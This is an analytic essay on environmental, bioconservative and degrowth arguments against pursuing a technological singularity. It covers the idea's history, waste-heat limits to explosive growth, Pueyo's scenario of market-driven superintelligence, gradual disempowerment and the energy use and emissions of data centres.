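# Ecological and Bioconservative Arguments Against Pursuing a Technological Singularity

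## What is the singularity, and who argues against pursuing it?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which greater-than-human intelligence changes technology so fast that human affairs as we know them cannot continue. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea between the 1950s and the 1990s, and the American inventor Ray Kurzweil has been its best-known advocate since 2005. He expects it to end disease, scarcity and perhaps death. Many critics think it will never arrive, and many others fear that people will lose control of the machines that bring it about. Other critics, drawing on environmental thought and bioethics, argue that nobody should try to bring about a singularity, even if it is possible and the machines do what their makers intend.

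### Where the idea came from

The term goes back to *John von Neumann* (1958), an obituary by his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam recalled a conversation about the acceleration of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. He gave the idea one sentence, which doesn't mention machines smarter than people. Von Neumann's own published worry was about a lack of room. In *Can We Survive Technology?*, a 1955 essay for Fortune, he wrote that technological progress now had to take place in an environment both "undersized and underorganized". Industry had been able to spread over ever more territory since the mid-eighteenth century, but that safety margin was gone.

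The historian Henry Adams was a forerunner of the singularity idea. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe how he derived a general "Law of Acceleration" in 1904 from the rate at which coal extraction doubled. He later extended the law to thought itself and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

The mechanism most people now have in mind came from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, each generation faster than the last, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this feedback loop an intelligence explosion.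 Its result is usually called superintelligence, meaning a system much more capable than the best humans in practically every field. Good was in favour of building an ultraintelligent machine, and opened by claiming that human survival depends on doing so early. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, applied the word "singularity" to Good's machine. In a 1983 essay, quoted in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he compared the coming change to the centre of a black hole, which nobody can see into. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement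 of the brain. He wrote that he would "be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." His tone is uneasy throughout, and he wrote that a machine like Good's would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Kurzweil is more optimistic and more specific. In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he defined the singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he kept his earlier predictions that a machine will be able to pass for a person in written conversation by 2029 and that the singularity will arrive around 2045, when people will have merged with AI and extended their minds "many millions-fold".

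Kurzweil bases those dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that each advance in information technology makes the next one easier to design, so the price of computing falls exponentially. The record for computing is good. By his figures, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he wrote the second book as it had in 2005, roughly eighteen years earlier. That is a doubling about every sixteen months.

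The step from computing to technology in general is much shakier. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil says that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, and he concludes that the twenty-first century will hold about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Applying the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade gives roughly this figure: 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460. A smoothly rising rate gives about 14,800 years. If the rate doubled every twenty years, the century would hold about 900 years of progress, and there is no agreed unit of progress for determining which doubling time is right.

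### Three meanings of one word

These writers do not all mean the same thing by "singularity." On the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted ideas about the singularity into three schools. Kurzweil's school, accelerating change, holds that technology speeds up its own progress along smooth curves, so that one can date its milestones in advance. Good's school, the intelligence explosion, holds that once minds improve minds, progress leaves the old curve and surges until it hits physical limits. Vinge's school, the event horizon, is named after the boundary of a black hole. It holds that nobody can predict what follows the creation of a superhuman mind, because one would have to be at least as clever to know what it would do.

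The three ideas support one another in their modest forms, but Yudkowsky pointed out that their strong forms contradict one another. For example, anyone who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) to 2099 is predicting events beyond the horizon, where prediction is supposedly impossible, and assuming that superhuman engineers would work no faster than human ones.

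The first two meanings differ mathematically. Exponential growth, however steep, is finite on every date, while a true singularity is a quantity that becomes infinite at a definite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that a process that advances in generations reaches a singularity exactly when the lengths of the generations add up to a finite sum and the gains add up to infinity. If the first generation of machines takes two years and each later one takes half as long as its parent, infinitely many generations fit into 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years. A toy model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985 also shortens each generation and reaches infinity at the end of four years. If the generations do not get shorter in this way, no singularity follows, however large each gain is. Nobody expects the physical world to allow a literal infinity, and Kurzweil stresses that his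 "singularity" is a metaphor.

The critics' arguments don't require the infinity either, but they do depend on which meaning of "singularity" is used. If growth in computing takes land, water, metal and energy, then accelerating change does ecological harm even without superintelligence. The objection that humanity would be displaced applies only if there is superintelligence, or a merger with it. If the singularity is an event horizon beyond which nobody can predict the future, then nobody can vouch for its benefits or harms, which is a problem for both sides. Kurzweil's book makes many confident promises about life after the singularity, but he also concedes in it that we cannot say with confidence what that life will be like.

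Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, distinguished a singularity of machines, which writers mostly present as a threat, from a singularity of enhanced humans, which they mostly present as a triumph. Bioconservatives object to the second kind.

### What its advocates promise

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that people would be able to live as long as they want. In Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, his own summary of his later book, he expects medicine to solve aging within five to ten years. He says that people who look after their health will reach "longevity escape velocity" between 2029 and 2035, when each passing year will add more than a year to the time they have left. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) reports his claim that the first person to live to 1,000 may already have been born. He also expects digital biology to cure diseases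 and machines to make almost any product from cheap raw materials and information. On a question-and-answer page for *The Singularity Is Near*, he promises tiny robots that overcome pollution and poverty. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* quotes his comparison that energy will become so cheap that violence over goods will look as silly as a fight over a PDF. The same review says he expects AI to pull the world back from climate change and ecosystem collapse. Kurzweil admits that humanity's survival is in question if it fails to manage the transition.

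### Three claims that people confuse

The claim that the singularity will not happen is a prediction, not an argument against pursuing it. Some people who make this prediction doubt that machines can think at all; Vinge named the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle. Others doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports the objection that Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom treat intelligence as a single scale with no upper limit, without examining whether it is one. In Eden's account, the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts both acceleration and superintelligence but denies that they would amount to a break in history.

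The warning that the singularity may go wrong by accident is about control. Serious writers worry that a powerful system, indifferent to people, will pursue a goal that leaves them out. Hardly any of these writers expect machines to hate us. Someone with only this objection would welcome a singularity once engineers had made it safe. I. J. Good belongs in this group because he added the condition that his machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

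Ecological and bioconservative critics argue that the singularity is not worth pursuing even if it succeeds, which is a judgement of value. Vinge, who did not oppose technology, illustrates how such a judgement can arise. He was troubled even by the best possible outcome, in which humans become their own successors and death is optional. He thought a mind that never grew would resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years, while one that grew without end would have little fellow-feeling left for the person it had once been. Nothing malfunctions in this scenario, or in the last of Kurzweil's six epochs of cosmic history, in which intelligence spreads through the universe and turns ordinary matter into "computronium", matter arranged for the greatest possible density of computation. Someone who loves forests as they are can object to that outcome without believing that anyone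 has made a mistake.

There are two reasons to debate the worth of a singularity even though it may never happen. First, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* argues that an event of very high impact deserves discussion even if its probability is very low. Second, the pursuit itself does harm, because companies dig mines and build power stations for it whether or not the singularity ever happens.

### The camps

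Bioconservatives want to protect human nature, or the human condition, from deep technological alteration. They range from religious conservatives to left-wing environmentalists, and the Americans Leon Kass and Michael Sandel are among the best known. Neo-Luddites, who take their name from the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, want people to reject technologies that harm communities, freedom or nature. An ecoluddite is a neo-Luddite whose main concern is the living world. The label is rare in scholarship and few people apply it to themselves, but the position has no other short name. Degrowth economists want rich countries to plan cuts in their energy and material use, and to aim for wellbeing instead of output.

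On the other side, transhumanists want people to be free to use technology to exceed their biological limits, even to the point of becoming posthuman, with capacities far beyond those of any present human. Ecomodernists want more advanced technology so that human prosperity no longer depends on damaging nature. Accelerationists want society to speed up technological change as a matter of policy.

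Neither side is a unified group. An ecomodernist may want nuclear power and dense cities but have no interest in posthumans, and a bioconservative may be happy with economic growth. Most of the critics also argued against something smaller than a singularity. Sandel objected to the genetic design of children, and degrowth economists objected to the pursuit of a rising GDP. Whether their arguments also work against a singularity depends on the argument.

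### How near it looks in late 2026

Heads of AI companies have borrowed Vinge's metaphor. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* quotes Elon Musk saying in February 2025 that humanity was "on the event horizon", and Sam Altman of OpenAI saying four months later that humanity was past it and the takeoff had started.

Recent results in mathematics offer evidence of what AI can do. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and its model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 that limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day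 with several checking programs. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. On the same day Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Their result is stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September.

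Claims that the singularity is near warrant caution. Success in mathematics does not amount to superiority in practically every field, and getting from one to the other requires Good's loop. Musk and Altman also run companies that build the technology they are announcing. Good's deadline passed in 2000 and Adams's in 2025, though Vinge's predicted period has another four years to run. Still, the mathematical proofs already exist, and they make it harder to dismiss the question of whether a singularity is worth pursuing by saying that it could never happen.

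### The case as an argument

Put together from its several sources, the case against pursuing a singularity has five premises.

1. Technological acceleration on the scale that a singularity needs damages the living world.
2. A singularity would deeply alter human beings, or displace them.
3. It risks losses that nobody could ever undo.
4. The benefits do not outweigh the damage, the alteration and the risk.
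5. Societies can refuse to pursue it.

The conclusion is that they should refuse.

Few critics hold all five premises with equal conviction. A degrowth economist who doesn't care about human enhancement can drop premise 2 and keep the rest, and a bioconservative can do the same with premise 1. Every version of the case needs premise 4, which requires comparing goods as different as a cured disease and a living reef. Vinge denied premise 5. He thought the competitive advantage of each advance in automation was so compelling that a law against it would only ensure that somebody else got there first.

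## Can the Earth support runaway machine-driven growth?

Critics who say that a singularity would damage the living world can appeal to physics. Growth uses energy, which turns into heat, and the Earth can shed only so much heat without becoming too warm for its living things. Anything that keeps doubling reaches such a limit sooner than most people expect.

In *Appendix L*, a supplement to one of his books, the historian Michael Bess takes Kurzweil's forecasts literally to show where endless doubling leads. He halves the time each doubling takes, from 14 years to 7 to 3.5 and so on. After fifteen doublings, or about 27 years, all the technological change of the twentieth century would fit into eight hours. Bess finds this absurd, but the absurdity comes from halving the doubling time. With Kurzweil's steady doubling every decade, the rate of progress after 27 years would be about 6.5 times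 its starting rate, and a twentieth century's worth of change would take roughly three years.

Bess's other example, a nuclear chain reaction, is more persuasive. Each splitting atom sets off two more, so the number doubles repeatedly within a tiny fraction of a second. The doubling stops when the reaction uses up its fuel or blows it apart.

A growing economy would probably overheat the Earth before running out of fuel. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, count all the deuterium in the oceans as fuel for future fusion reactors, which gives humanity over twenty million times the energy in its remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium. But at every growth rate they tried, from 1% to 15% a year, waste heat would heat the Earth's surface to boiling point before the deuterium ran out.

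### How fast could an automated economy grow?

Labour limits growth today because a country can build factories much faster than it can raise people to work in them. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the funder Coefficient Giving, examines what would happen if AI could do all the work that people do, including controlling robots. He starts from US government tables for 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from every other. He treats robots and chips as additional products for those industries to make, then uses a method of von Neumann's to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow.

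Output doubles about once a year. With construction delays, doubling takes longer, but still well under two years. Giving up fossil fuels would bring it closer to two years. If people consumed half the output, the economy would double every 20 months.

Binder assumes no new science and no superintelligence, so a singularity might bring even faster growth. He expects growth to be slower at first, with the first doubling of electricity generation taking about four years. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* puts the current doubling time for robot production at about three years, and estimates that a shortage of precision gears would limit humanoid robot production to roughly 500,000 a year until suppliers expand. In Binder's account, raw materials don't stop the boom because mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in the cost of ore matters little. However,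 his tables don't include the condition of the land around the mines.

### Waste heat

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether it drives a car or trains a neural network. Heat from coal, gas or nuclear fuel adds to what the Sun supplies, because that energy would otherwise have stayed in the ground. The Earth can get rid of this extra heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to get warmer to radiate more.

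Waste heat is too small to be a concern today. Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy* puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at 600 exajoules, an average of 19 trillion watts. Spread over the Earth's 510 trillion square metres, that is 0.037 watts per square metre. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, compare a similar figure with the 2.7 watts per square metre that human greenhouse gases add.

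A hundredfold rise in energy use would release 3.7 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, or 3.9 if today's use is rounded up to 20 terawatts. The IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, estimates that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air has a warming effect of about 3.9 watts per square metre. If energy use grows at a yearly rate of *r*, it will rise a hundredfold in ln 100 ÷ ln(1 + *r*) years.

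In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), the physicist Tom Murphy takes 2.3% annual growth in energy use as a fair summary of the past century, because that rate multiplies energy use by ten every hundred years. At that rate, energy use rises a hundredfold in about 200 years. At 30% a year, a common threshold for "explosive" growth, the same rise takes 18 years.

Several writers have also worked out when the oceans would boil. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, calculates that raising the Earth's equilibrium temperature from 15°C to 100°C would take about 220,000 terawatts of extra heat. The table starts from 19 terawatts.

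| Yearly growth in energy use | Years to a hundredfold rise | Years until the balance temperature reaches 100°C |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (the actual rise in 2025) | 273 | 555 |
| 2.3% (Murphy's long-run rate) | 203 | 412 |
| 15% (data centres, from Nachtrieb and Smith) | 33 | 67 |
| 30% | 18 | 36 |
| 100% (Binder's yearly doubling) | 7 | 14 |

The boiling dates deserve some suspicion. Nachtrieb and Smith get 67 years by applying the 15% growth rate of data centres to all the energy humanity uses. Data centres draw only about 0.05 terawatts, and growth from that level would take about a century to reach the same point. Smith also works for the rocket company Blue Origin, and the paper recommends collecting solar power in space. Naudé assumes that superintelligence raises economic growth to 35% a year and that energy use grows nine-tenths as fast. He gets 26 years, but his own energy growth rate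 of 31.5% gives 30.

These dates also leave out the time oceans take to warm. All the heat released in Naudé's thirty years would raise the ocean's average temperature by only about 4°C. But the delay would be short, because another decade of the same growth would supply the remaining heat.

Living things would be harmed long before that. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, 3.7 watts per square metre warms the surface by 1.1°C if nothing else changes. But warmer air also holds more water vapour, and ice melts. With such feedbacks included, the IPCC's best estimate for a doubling of carbon dioxide is about 3°C, and a similar amount of waste heat should have a broadly similar effect, in addition to any warming from greenhouse gases. Chaisson (2014), in *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society*, leaves out the feedbacks and so calculates that 3°C of warming would take 4,800 terawatts,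 which he expects after 280 years of 2% growth. Balbi and Lingam use 6°C as a threshold for the biosphere, because in some ecological models rapid warming of that size causes biodiversity to collapse worldwide. At 30% growth, their formula reaches that threshold in 24 years.

The calculation depends on two assumptions. The first is that energy use grows as fast as output. Binder builds this into his model by holding production methods fixed, which makes every input grow in step with output, but he doubts that methods would stay fixed for more than a few doublings.

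The other assumption is that the energy is new to the Earth's surface. This is true of fossil fuels, fission and fusion, but not of sunlight that falls on the ground, which would have warmed the Earth anyway. Solar panels still add some heat because they are usually darker than the ground they cover. Balbi and Lingam show that a perfectly black, perfectly efficient panel adds heat equal to about 30% of the power it delivers. Real panels add more heat per unit of power. For example, a panel might turn 20% of the sunlight that hits it into electricity and absorb 90% overall. Over pale desert that reflects 35% of sunlight, it would absorb an extra 25%, which is more than the electricity it yields. Over ground that reflects 20%, the extra heat would be half the electricity.

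Solar power therefore eases the heat problem, but at very large scale it needs a great deal of land. If panels produce 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, generating 1,900 terawatts would mean covering about a third of the world's land, which is little improvement for anyone who cares about what now lives there.

Murphy doesn't expect waste heat to ever become a serious concern. He thinks energy use will peak for other reasons, possibly within decades, and offers the calculation to show that endless growth is impossible. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of arguments about AI and the economy, accepts that physics must eventually stop growth, but judges it "very unlikely" that fundamental limits would block explosive growth this century.

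That judgement and the ecological objection can both be right. The review is about whether growth could happen, and factories could run well on a planet six degrees warmer, even though farms and coral reefs could not thrive there.

Waste heat is an argument against growth that continues after everyone has reached abundance, but not against reaching it. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take somewhat more than ten times today's physical output. At today's energy use per unit of output, a tenfold rise would release less than 0.4 watts of waste heat per square metre, about a seventh of what greenhouse gases now add.

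### Can output grow while energy use stays flat?

Ecomodernists reply that output can grow without a matching rise in energy use, which they call decoupling. The record partly supports them. According to Rice University, energy use has grown sixfold and the world economy fourteenfold since the first edition of the Statistical Review of World Energy. The Energy Institute's *Global electrification reaches tipping point as energy demand hits record highs* (2026) announced the 75th yearly edition. Together, these figures imply that energy use per unit of output has fallen by about 1.1% a year over some 74 years. Murphy gets the same rate from other data. In 2025 energy use rose by 1.7% while the world economy grew by roughly 3%, so energy use per unit of output fell slightly faster than the long-run average.

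This is relative decoupling, in which energy use grows more slowly than the economy. A cap on waste heat would require absolute decoupling, in which the economy grows without using more energy. Several rich countries report absolute decoupling, but Murphy points to a study of Switzerland that found much of the apparent gain came from moving industry abroad, which the world as a whole can't do.

The historical decline in energy per unit of output makes little difference if growth is explosive. If output grows by 30% a year while energy per unit of output falls by 1.1%, the hundredfold rise in energy use is delayed by less than a year. On a more generous reading of the record, energy use grows about two-thirds as fast as output, and the rise takes 26 years instead of 18. To keep energy use flat, energy per unit of output would have to fall by 23% every year. That would require a tenfold gain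 in efficiency in nine years, and most machines can't improve that much. Electric motors already turn 80 to 90% of their energy into motion, and Murphy puts LED lamps within a factor of three of the theoretical limit. Computing has much more room for improvement, but people also use more of it as it gets cheaper.

Murphy argues that even growth in things that use hardly any energy or material, such as counselling, art or software, must eventually stop. In Murphy's example, physical activity makes up half the economy and then stops growing, while the economy as a whole still grows by 2.3% a year. The physical share falls to 5% after a century and 0.5% after two. Food, energy and materials would by then cost almost nothing relative to incomes, and one person could afford to buy the whole supply and raise the price. Murphy concludes that scarce necessities will always keep a substantial share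 of spending, which limits how large the rest of the economy can grow. At 30% growth, the physical share would fall from 50% to 5% in nine years.

His conclusion doesn't quite follow. Farming makes up only about 1% of the American economy, even though everybody has to eat, because people who have enough food don't spend extra income on more of it. A fixed supply of food could stay cheap for a fixed number of well-fed people. But it would become expensive if something with unlimited demand competed for the same land and energy, as a multiplying population of machines might.

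Abbot and Malani (2025) offer the most careful reply from economics in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*. They combine a standard model of production with a simple climate model, and assume that a larger population produces more innovation. Under a plausible range of assumptions, waste heat either never constrains growth or does so in a few hundred years. They also find that productivity gains at historical rates can support combined economic and population growth of 1.2% a year. This fairly answers Murphy's argument when it is used against ordinary growth. It does little to support hopes of 30% growth, and even less to counter Binder's forecast, which is about physical output.

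### Could industry move into space?

In *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth*, Hein and Rudelle (2020) estimate that 2% growth would reach the heat limit within a few centuries at best, even with plentiful fusion power and a tolerance for warming of up to 7°C. They conclude that any further growth would have to take place in space.

Moving industry into space makes sense for computing, because a data centre in orbit radiates its heat into space and sends down only signals. Nachtrieb and Smith report that SpaceX has applied for permission to launch a constellation of these data centres. The case is weaker for other industries. Power collected in orbit and beamed to the ground adds new heat at the surface, and Chaisson calculates that beaming down an extra 4% of the sunlight the Earth receives would warm it by 3°C. The first generations of rockets, panels and chips also have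 to come from mines and factories on Earth, so most of the environmental damage would happen before moving industry off the planet brought much relief.

Growth in space would also reach a limit. If energy use grew by 30% a year from today's level, it would equal the Sun's entire output in about 117 years.

### A superintelligence that serves the market

An economy that grew tenfold and then stopped would not overheat the Earth, but somebody or something would have to stop it. Pueyo (2018) gives reasons to fear that nobody would do so in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*.

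Salvador Pueyo, an ecologist in Barcelona, makes his argument through a thought experiment. He imagines that engineers have solved the problem of making machines pursue the goals they are given, and that superintelligence appears in a "neoliberal" world, by which he means one where governments see their main job as creating and supporting markets and otherwise don't interfere. In this scenario, companies hand more and more decisions to software because it makes better ones. Each machine does what is good for the company that runs it, and none is hostile or disobedient.

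Pueyo then asks which companies would come to dominate. His answer is those that grow fastest, and he holds that a company's growth depends above all on its retained earnings, the money it keeps after paying everyone else. He adds up the retained earnings (RE) of all companies in one equation:

RE = F(R, L, K) − wL − (i + δ)K − g

F is everything the economy produces. It depends on natural resources (R), labour (L), capital (K, including the intelligent machines) and the state of the environment. The remaining terms are costs, and competition creates pressure to reduce each of them.

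| Term | What it stands for | Where competition pushes it |
|---|---|---|
| wL | wages | to bare subsistence, or to zero once machines are cheaper |
| iK | dividends and interest paid to households | towards zero |
| δK | wear and tear on capital | down, unless rivals' innovations force early replacement |
| g | taxes, minus what governments pay back | to whatever governments can negotiate in return for serving markets |

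The row for dividends is surprising because most forecasts of an automated economy expect workers to lose and owners to become very rich. Pueyo expects the owners to lose too, because a company that pays them has less to invest than one that pays nobody. Binder's figures show how strong this effect could be, although he calculated them for whole economies. Suppose two companies start at equal size. One reinvests everything and doubles every 12 months, while the other gives half its output to people and doubles every 20 months. After ten years, the first has grown 1,024-fold and the second 64-fold, so the second company's share of their combined size has fallen from half to 6%.

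Pueyo points out that people could remain cheaper than machines for some tasks, because human bodies consist of common elements that nature recycles, while machines depend on scarce ones. People might therefore survive as workers, but he finds little comfort in this. Software would get as much work as possible out of each person, and advertising, which already persuades people to want more and work longer to get it, would become far more effective.

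If people received no profits and at most minimal wages, they could buy very little. Companies would then sell mainly to other companies that were also trying to grow, and the system would expand without serving anyone's purpose.

Ecosystems would suffer for similar reasons. Superintelligent companies would waste very little, but they would put each saving into further growth. With enough knowledge, they could replace scarce materials with other materials, or make substitutes for products that now come from living species, so that energy became the only real constraint. A forest would then have no commercial value beyond the energy and space it used.

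Bostrom has answered worries of this kind by arguing that the future economy will be so large that even a minute share of it would be a fortune. Pueyo replies that this depends on what the wealth consists of. If the growth is mostly digital while food still needs land and energy that companies want for other things, the price of food rises along with the economy, and a minute share buys very little food. His example is the use of crops for biofuel, which he connects to recent famines. Murphy's argument relies on the same competition for land and energy.

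### Does the argument hold?

Pueyo adopts the idea, from John Kenneth Galbraith and some later economists, that companies maximise their growth, whereas standard economics holds that they maximise profit. The difference matters mainly for owners. Either kind of company would pay workers as little as it can and ignore any damage to ecosystems that it isn't charged for, but one that seeks profit on its owners' behalf has no reason to stop paying them.

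The evidence on owners favours the standard view so far. Many of the world's largest companies pay out much of their profit in dividends and share buybacks, and rivals that hoard their earnings haven't driven them out. Shareholders can replace managers who keep too much, and few people will invest in a company that promises never to pay them. Pueyo answers that companies with no effective owner, or owned only by other companies, wouldn't need outside investors once they could finance themselves. That is possible, but laws determine whether such companies may exist and how large they may become.

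The scenario's weak point is law, because it excludes serious regulation by definition. A tax that applies equally to every company slows them all without changing which of them wins, so competition between companies is no reason to expect the tax to disappear. The same is true of a rule that every company must pay a fixed share of its profit to people. Pueyo's equation also has no term for what companies pay the public for using natural resources. If citizens jointly owned the land, the minerals and the right to release heat, and charged companies for using them, they would have an income even if wages and dividends were zero, and the charge would also protect ecosystems.

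Pueyo foresees this kind of reply and lists three obstacles. Globalisation makes it hard for governments to take power back from markets. Nobody knows how to write rules for software as varied as AI. And people who live off companies they no longer understand or control are like parasites, which in nature survive only by breeding fast. The second obstacle has shrunk since he wrote, because the European Union passed a long AI law in 2024, though the law doesn't address the competition he describes. The third is a doubtful analogy, since pensioners also live off companies they don't control, and courts and elections protect them well enough.

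The first obstacle is the most serious. A tax works only if it applies to all competitors, and countries compete as companies do. In Binder's model, a country with a two-year lead has four times its rival's output. A government that taxed or restrained its machines to protect people and forests would fall behind one that didn't.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming growth-maximising companies, neoliberal governments or rebellious machines. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight, buy and take part. As AI takes over these roles, the pressure to keep people satisfied disappears. A loss of human influence in one area speeds up losses in the others. For example, companies that no longer depend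 on human workers can use their money to change the laws that protect those workers.

Binder makes the same argument about states, writing that full automation "could make every state a petrostate." Governments that need citizens as taxpayers and soldiers have to listen to them, while rulers funded by oil can ignore their people and often do.

Gradual disempowerment strengthens Pueyo's case at its weakest point. Regulation was the obvious way to stop the mechanism he describes, but governments might lose interest in regulating on people's behalf if they no longer depend on them. The argument also relies on less economic theory, because institutions don't have to maximise anything, provided that they gradually come to serve whatever they depend on.

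However, this argument rests on incentives, and history contains exceptions. Norway has had vast oil revenues for half a century and remains one of the world's most accountable democracies. It was a democracy before it found the oil, which suggests that the outcome depends on how strong a country's institutions are when the money arrives. The argument also doesn't show that ecosystems would do worse than they do now, since institutions that depend on people have also damaged them.

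### Pueyo's alternative

Pueyo doubts that governments could police millions of fast-changing programs, so he would rather change what makes a company succeed. Customers, investors and public bodies would favour companies that pay good wages and use few resources, so that these grow and others shrink. He suggests using the "common good balance sheet" of the Austrian writer Christian Felber, in which a company reports its social and environmental record as it now reports its finances. He also wants international trade under democratic control, and people to aim for having enough instead of having more. He thinks this version of degrowth has to begin well before superintelligence arrives, while people still have the power to change course.

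He is hopeful because the rich would have a reason to join in. They can protect themselves from climate change and poverty, but in his scenario machines replace them too. But a shared danger doesn't by itself produce cooperation, because each owner and each country can agree that the race is ruinous and still not want to be the one that drops out.

Degrowth supporters also disagree about technology. In 2009 Serge Latouche called for a moratorium on technological innovation, while in 2023 Jason Hickel wrote that degrowth scholars embrace technological change as long as it is feasible, ecologically sound and just. The environmental activist Max Wilbert, who contrasts these two leading figures of the movement, regards Hickel's position as a surrender and wants people to reject technological development altogether. Pueyo is closer to Hickel. He doesn't propose a ban on AI and would let democracies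 decide how far to develop it, though he admits the decision would not be easy.

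## Could superintelligence repair the environmental damage done to build it?

Some people who build AI accept that it adds to environmental damage but want to build it quickly anyway, because they expect it to repair the damage later. In his September 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*, Sam Altman listed "fixing the climate" among the triumphs he expected AI to make commonplace eventually, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's CEO vision of humanity's AI-powered glorious future*. He didn't explain how AI would do this. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'* (Morris, 2024) quotes his guess at when superintelligence could arrive. Two to three thousand days from the essay's publication would be between March 2030 and December 2032.

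The same year, an interviewer asked Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, whether AI's energy needs were compatible with climate goals. According to ITPro, he replied that "we're not going to hit the climate goals anyway", because the world isn't organised to do it, and that "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". TechSpot reports that he also expected AI's needs to swamp any gains from conservation.

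In *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, the AI critic Gary Marcus pointed out that Schmidt has a large stake in companies that build AI. Schmidt now has a stake in powering AI too. Fortune (2026) reports that he co-founded Bolt, which will supply data centres in West Texas with gas-fired power at first, and later with renewables and perhaps nuclear. These interests are a reason to check his argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong.

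Written out in full, the bet has five premises.

1. The world will miss its climate goals whether or not it restrains AI.
2. Building data centres as fast as possible, with whatever power is to hand, brings superintelligence sooner.
3. A superintelligence would find remedies that people would not find in time.
4. People would put those remedies to use.
5. The remedies would make good the damage, including whatever happened in the meantime.

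Schmidt was right about the best-known climate goal, limiting warming to 1.5°C. Evans (2026), summarizing the International Energy Agency's (IEA) latest World Energy Outlook for Carbon Brief, reports that the world is on course for at least 2.4°C this century. Even in the scenario where warming returns to 1.5°C by 2100, it first reaches 1.7°C and stays above the goal for decades. But further emissions would still do harm, since each extra tonne causes about as much warming after the goal is missed as before.

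### What AI uses and emits

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was 1.7% of the world's total, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts at 28,600 TWh. The agency expects data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, and Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports a newer forecast of about 1,000 TWh. AI accounts for only part of this, but consumption at data centres that specialise in AI grew by 50% in 2025.

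The largest of these sites can now draw as much power as a city. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the computers at New Carlisle, which Amazon and Anthropic share, can draw 1,037 megawatts, while San Diego uses about 800 on average. At full power for a year, those computers would use 9 TWh, nearly 2% of what all data centres used in 2025. A Microsoft site in Wisconsin should be more than twice as large by 2028. Epoch AI expects four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

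The IEA's *AI and climate change* attributed about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to data centres' electricity in 2025, or 0.5% of global emissions from burning fuel. That excludes backup generators and chip manufacturing. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports the agency's latest forecast, in which electricity use doubles over the same period. A 70% rise in emissions from twice as much electricity implies that each unit will produce only 15% less carbon dioxide. Gas will supply around 60% of the power for American data centres in 2030, and coal nearly half of the power for Chinese ones, though renewables will supply about 70% in the European Union.

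The Energy Mix's *Study Estimates Magnitude of U.S. Data Centre Pollution* (2026) describes a Harvard study which found that the 400 largest American data centres emitted more greenhouse gas in a year than Denmark, even before the AI boom had properly started.

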